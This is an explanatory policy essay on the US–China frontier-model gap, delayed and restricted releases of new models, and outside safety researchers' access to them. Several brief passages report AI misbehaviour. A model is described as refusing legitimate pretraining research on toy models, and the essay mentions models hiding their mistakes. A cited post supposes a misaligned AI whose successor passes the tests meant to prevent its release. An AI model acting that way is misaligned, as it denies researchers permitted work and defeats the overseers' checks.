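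Individual cases differ widely from the average, however. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations, cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that without any overseas computing power, the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. (VOA uses "SI", for superintelligence, where most people write AI.) Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing distillation slows updates to existing models fairly soon, while losing chips mostly affects the large pretraining runs behind the next flagship model.

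### Four months or seven?

Epoch AI's measurements of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to contradict a seven-month Chinese lag. They show that since January 2026 the strongest open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have been only four months behind the best closed models on average. If that were the real Chinese lag, a 90-day wait in America could give China the lead.

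Much of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that a model has caught up. Scores on its index are uncertain, so it counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is statistically significantly better. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* explains that the lag would be six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to match the closed model's. The size of the gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It averages eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year.

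Other estimates are in the same range, so ChinaTalk's holds up fairly well, at least for models the public can use. The UK's AI Security Institute found, according to NDTV, that leading Chinese open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and says the gap could widen to nine months.

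The measured gap between American and Chinese models probably understates the gap inside the laboratories. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, says in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models. Release delays add to the understatement. If American companies hold back their best models while Chinese laboratories keep publishing theirs, the measured gap shrinks even if the Chinese laboratories aren't catching up. This may explain some of the apparent narrowing in 2026. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models.

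All these figures are also backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. How long the Americans can wait without being caught depends on the second number, which is harder to know. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* cites a forecast by the American think tank IAPS that China will have an equivalent model in February 2027. That would be a lag of about a year, though the head of a Chinese laboratory had promised an equivalent before the end of 2026.

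### Three models that outsiders had to wait for

Outside researchers used to lose little when a company kept a model to itself for a few weeks. Successive models were similar, so the best public one was nearly as good as whatever the company's staff had. In 2026, companies held models back for longer, and the differences between successive models grew.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It chose partners based on whether a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic for many people, which left out most independent safety researchers. By late June, four months after Anthropic's staff started using the model, the company still hadn't released it to the public.

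Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, but a government directive soon forced it to suspend access to both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that Mythos 5 came back first, on a limited basis, and that the White House then asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it in stages instead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that such restrictions endangered the strategy of winning the race with China.

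The 18 days without Fable 5 probably set outside researchers back only a little. If the model made their work 1.25 times as fast as the best model still available did, they lost less than four days. By the same arithmetic, they lost more time during the four months without Mythos Preview, but still only weeks.

The loss would grow rapidly if AI research sped up the way the AI Futures Project expects. In one projection from its model, the newest AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while an AI three months older makes it about twice as fast. An outside team with the older AI would do a little under 30% less work than an equivalent team inside the company. By February 2029, the newest AI makes research 84 times as fast and the three-month-old one nine times, so the outside team would do almost 90% less. The group's more recent forecasts put these speedups earlier. The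 comparison overstates the gap for policy and conceptual work, which AI speeds up less than programming.

Delays also affect independent safety researchers, who need to study the newest models as well as use them. An older model can summarise papers or write code almost as well, but testing it won't show whether the newest model hides its mistakes. The people best placed to contradict a company about its model could therefore be the last to get access to it, when it might already be being used to build its successor.

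Access also isn't much use if safeguards block the work. Fable 5 refused some research involving pretraining, even on toy models, although other researchers used it to study small networks without trouble. Evaluators can ask for a version without these restrictions. METR got one from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol, but another evaluator, Apollo Research, said in the summer that it had no such access to Fable 5. A developer's own staff probably don't face the same refusals, so stricter safeguards would widen the gap between them and outside researchers even if everyone got the model on the same day.

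A waiting period could narrow this gap if the company released the model while its own capability researchers were still waiting to use it. If the company also postponed release, the exemption for safety work would help its own safety staff but not outside researchers.

### Would companies release them anyway?

Companies may decide to keep research-capable models to themselves without any rule. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Half of the 20 expected companies to keep them internal and 20% expected a public release. The rest thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or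 government intervention. (The paper's abstract has a higher count, 17 of the 25, for the looser prediction that companies or governments will increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.)

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a company wouldn't want to speed up its competitors. In ten interviews, researchers mentioned the shortage of chips, which forces a company to choose between using its chips for customers and using them for its own research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. In six interviews, researchers mentioned security, including the risk that others would distil the model.

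Money was also the main reason participants gave for expecting release, and it came up in ten interviews. Companies have to keep raising billions from investors who want revenue to grow. In seven interviews, participants mentioned that governments might force companies to share access or at least disclose what they have. A few participants doubted that a company could keep its advantage secret for long, since staff change jobs and other laboratories make the same discoveries.

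These counts show which arguments researchers find natural, but they are weak evidence of what companies will do. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the selection wasn't random. The interviews also took place before Mythos. The Mythos case partly fits the prediction of secrecy, but within four months Anthropic released Fable 5, a publicly available model with more safeguards.

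A waiting period would give a company less reason to save chips for a model that its own capability researchers couldn't use yet, and more reason to sell access to it. Worry about competitors would still be a reason not to, unless the law also stopped competitors from using the model in their research.

### Who should get the newest model first?

In June, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it (thread reproduced in Willison, 2026). He argues that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, and that no company could use its best model to pull away from the others. In his view, Anthropic had done the opposite by using its top model for frontier research while restricting others who wanted to do the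 same.

Howard doesn't himself want to slow AI down. His argument is aimed at companies that say they do.

The proposal would narrow the gap between companies more than it would slow progress. If company A had the best model and company B were a month behind, B could use A's model in its research and overtake A. B would then have to abstain from using its own new model while A used it. Competitors would therefore still use the newest model to build the next one. Progress would also continue because A could keep working with its second-best model while abstaining from using its best. Chinese laboratories would be among those with access, which would reduce the American lead that Amodei wants to protect.

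*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's less formal blog, AI Futures Notes, also favours wider access, for safety reasons. It tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too. By the time a company is considering releasing an AI that could take over, it will already have used an earlier AI to build it. If that earlier AI had the wrong goals, its successor probably does too, and might be able to pass the tests meant to prevent its release. Holding back the public version would mostly mean that fewer people saw what was coming. It would also concentrate power in the few organisations that had the model. The post says Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it.

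Preventing misuse is an obvious reason to delay a public release. The post says a delay probably reduces the near-term risk when a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, though it describes that risk as quite low for models like Mythos. A delay can also give defenders a head start. But the post raises the concern that a long delay followed by a sudden release could leave society less prepared than a series of smaller steps. Giving the model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did, would miss most of the benefits of a public release.

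The post describes faster AI research as plausibly the biggest downside of releasing models. Other companies can distil a public model or use it to automate their research, which shortens the time left and reduces the leader's advantage. The same effect makes a release delay attractive to ChinaTalk. The post offers a guess that the benefits of release are larger, but doesn't estimate either.

For models that could do all or nearly all of AI research, the post favors public release before companies use them in their own research. Companies could release each model immediately and wait to use it internally, but competitors could then start copying it on the first day. To reduce this risk, the post suggests safeguards that block frontier AI research, as Anthropic has tried to do. These safeguards would have to distinguish a rival's capability research from an independent safety team's experiments,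 which Fable 5's safeguards did not always do.
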